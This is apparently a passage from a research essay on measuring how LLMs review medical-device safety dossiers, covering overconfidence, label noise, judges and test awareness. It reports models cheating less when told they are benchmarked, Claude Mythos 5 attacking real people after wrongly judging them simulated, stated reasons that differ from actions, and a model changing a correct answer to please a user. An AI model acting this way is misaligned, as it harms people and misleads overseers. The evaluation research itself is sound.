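A confident mistake is more serious when it could injure someone. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured such mistakes in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, for which a radiologist had marked the answer options that could lead to serious harm. An answer counts as *dangerous overconfidence* if it is wrong, the radiologist marked it as risky, and the model's confidence is at least 0.80.

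Confidence here means stability. The researchers asked most models each question 20 times and computed

confidence = 1 − (entropy of the answers) / (maximum possible entropy).

Entropy is zero when every answer is the same and highest when the answers are evenly spread. On a question with four options, a score of 0.80 requires at least 19 matching answers out of 20.

The models answered under six conditions. The table gives averages across all 34.

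| Evidence supplied | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Explanation written by a radiologist | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same, plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step AI search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as the model could hold | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

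The radiologist's explanations helped most, but the radiologist wrote them knowing the right answers, so they show the most that evidence could help. The multi-step search is closer to how a company might assemble a dossier. It made the models more accurate than a single search did, but it raised dangerous overconfidence from 5.7% to 8.0%, the same rate as with no evidence. A well-organized report that supports the wrong answer may persuade a model more than a set of loosely related passages.

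Good evidence reduced the number of high-risk errors but did little to reduce the share made confidently. Dividing the last column by the one before it suggests that about two thirds of high-risk errors were confident when no evidence was provided, and about three fifths when the radiologist's explanations were provided. These shares are rough because the two columns come from slightly different sets of answers. A hospital could not have caught the errors by discarding unstable answers, because average confidence without evidence was 95% on correct answers and 88% on high-risk errors.

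A model with a fixed blind spot will make the same mistake 20 times, so the stability of its answers is not the probability that they are right. Stability suits deployment verdicts as a measure because it identifies mistakes that asking again is unlikely to catch, such as approving the controller without its drift test in 19 of 20 fresh conversations. Researchers could count such cases separately from those where the verdict varies, and record how bad the missing evidence could turn out to be. The radiology rates themselves don't apply to deployment reviews, since a choice among four or five options is much easier to score than a review.

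### Labels, cues and judges

Experts can disagree about which answers are dangerous. In the study by Wind and colleagues, a second radiologist relabelled all 865 answer options without seeing the original labels. The two radiologists agreed on 59.8% of the high-risk labels, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses, and on 79.4% of the stricter "unsafe" labels. The disagreement was systematic, with one radiologist more inclined than the other to call an option dangerous. Models differ in the same way. The study's comparison between types of evidence is more reliable than its absolute rates because the same labels apply throughout.

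Wrong labels also make good reviewers look worse. If one label in ten were wrong, a reviewer who never made a mistake would seem to approve 90% of ready dossiers and 10% of unready ones, for a d′ of only 2.56. Dossiers on which the experts disagree are better reported separately than dropped. Dropping them would solve this problem, but it would also remove the borderline cases that partial safeguards tend to produce.

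Replacing the experts with a panel of models would be risky. Wind and colleagues combined models into four panels of three. When given no evidence, the panels got about 17% of the questions wrong. In about a third of those errors, all three members chose the same wrong answer, so a panel's label could be unanimous and still wrong.

A dossier can also reveal its label by accident. If researchers delete the drift test but leave "see Appendix 10" in the text, a model may notice the broken reference without understanding why the test matters. Dong and colleagues checked their questions for such cues by training a simple program to predict the answers from the wording, and the program did no better than chance on situations involving new tools. The same check would work on dossiers, and researchers should also vary which test is missing.

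When the model picks from fixed verdicts, a program can count them. If it writes conditions in free text, a person or an LLM judge has to read them, and an LLM judge should not be shown the dossier's label or what the user wanted. Gupta and Tanwisuth showed their judge only the model's response, asked it three times with different wordings, and sent disagreements to a panel. People should still check a sample, because their judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and blinding does not stop a judge from misreading a condition.

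### How many dossiers?

If a model approves 20 of 50 unready dossiers, the measured rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%. Asking about each dossier 20 times would not narrow the interval much, because the extra answers concern the same 50 dossiers. With 50 dossiers of each kind, the difference between the d′ values of 1.71 and 1.29 in the invented table could easily be due to chance.

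Small tests also limit the maximum d′. When a model approves every ready dossier, z(R) is infinite, so researchers usually add half an approval to the count and one dossier to the total. Twenty approvals out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%. With 20 dossiers of each kind, even a perfect reviewer would get a d′ of 3.96.

### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave differently if it infers that no patient will use the controller. It might search harder for a planted gap, which would make it look more careful than it is in real reviews, or it might approve carelessly because nothing is at stake.

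A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. In Anthropic's automated audit, this awareness seemed to shape a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, it changed the model's behaviour.

Telling a model that it is being tested can have a large effect on its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

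Researchers could add the same line to half their dossiers. A large change in the approval rate would show that awareness of being tested affects approvals. An unchanged rate would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may have recognised both halves as tests. A company could get better evidence by mixing a few matched dossiers into its ordinary reviews, as long as someone stops the false approvals from taking effect.

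A false approval should count even if the model says it assumed the dossier was invented, because a reviewer that can wrongly conclude that a real patient is fictional is dangerous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test, tried to attack real people unrelated to the task. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

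### Auditing the reasoning

Auditing a model's reasoning can help locate the error behind a wrong verdict. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) had one model audit another's reasoning without access to the right answer. The auditor checks whether the conclusion follows from the steps, whether evidence supports each claim, whether the model considered alternatives, and whether it mistook a correlation for a cause. This method is attractive for safety reviews because nobody may know yet whether the system is safe. If the model writes that the drift test is missing and then concludes that the tests for every listed fault have passed, an auditor can object without knowing anything else about the controller.

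In one experiment, six older models solved 500 maths problems while a user confidently suggested a wrong answer. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 90.2%. In one case, it calculated 45 and then answered 50 "to align with your suggestion". After a firm audit, its accuracy was 96.6%, and all the other models improved too. But the auditor in that case told the model to check its answer "without prioritizing external hints", which is a direct instruction to ignore the user. The baseline was also a single unaudited attempt, so some of the gain may come from having a second try.

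The audit helped less on 1,000 harder questions about cause and effect. Auditors caught 77% to 91% of the errors, but the models left about half of those uncorrected. The models also abandoned 21% to 32% of their correct answers when criticized, and GPT-4o became slightly less accurate than before. An audit is therefore better used to refer a verdict to a person for review than to make the model revise it.

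The result also depends on which model judges the responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to abandon 17% of its correct answers under criticism when GPT-4o judged its responses, but 33% when GPT-5.2 judged the same responses. Changing the judge also turned a net gain from criticism into a net loss.

In 51 of the questions about cause and effect, no audit helped any model, because the reasoning was coherent but wrong. Suppose a reviewer writes that the alarm caught nine varied faults, that drift resembles them, and that the alarm will therefore catch drift. An auditor who reads only this argument may accept it, but one who also has the dossier and the standard can ask for a tenth test, on drift. If neither the reviewer nor the auditor notices a gap, it will not appear in the record. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out this weakness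 in its own design for checking patients' risks before surgery.

A model's stated reasons may also differ from its real ones. In Clegg and colleagues' system, the model explained that it scored coverage by dividing the number of matched risks by the total. But the prompt it had written for the judge contained no such formula, only a question about what percentage of the main risks a report captured. Clegg and colleagues argue that only a calculation by a separate, traceable program, not an explanation like this one, would be evidence of how the judge reached its score. Järviniemi and colleagues found a sharper mismatch. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people.

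A model's reasoning is still worth reading, because approving a system after mentioning the missing test is a different problem from never mentioning it. Researchers can also test a model's stated reason for approving by changing the dossier. If the model cites the 1,000 clean days, they can remove the simulation report that describes them and ask again in a fresh conversation. If the model still approves just as often, the clean days did not decide the verdict.
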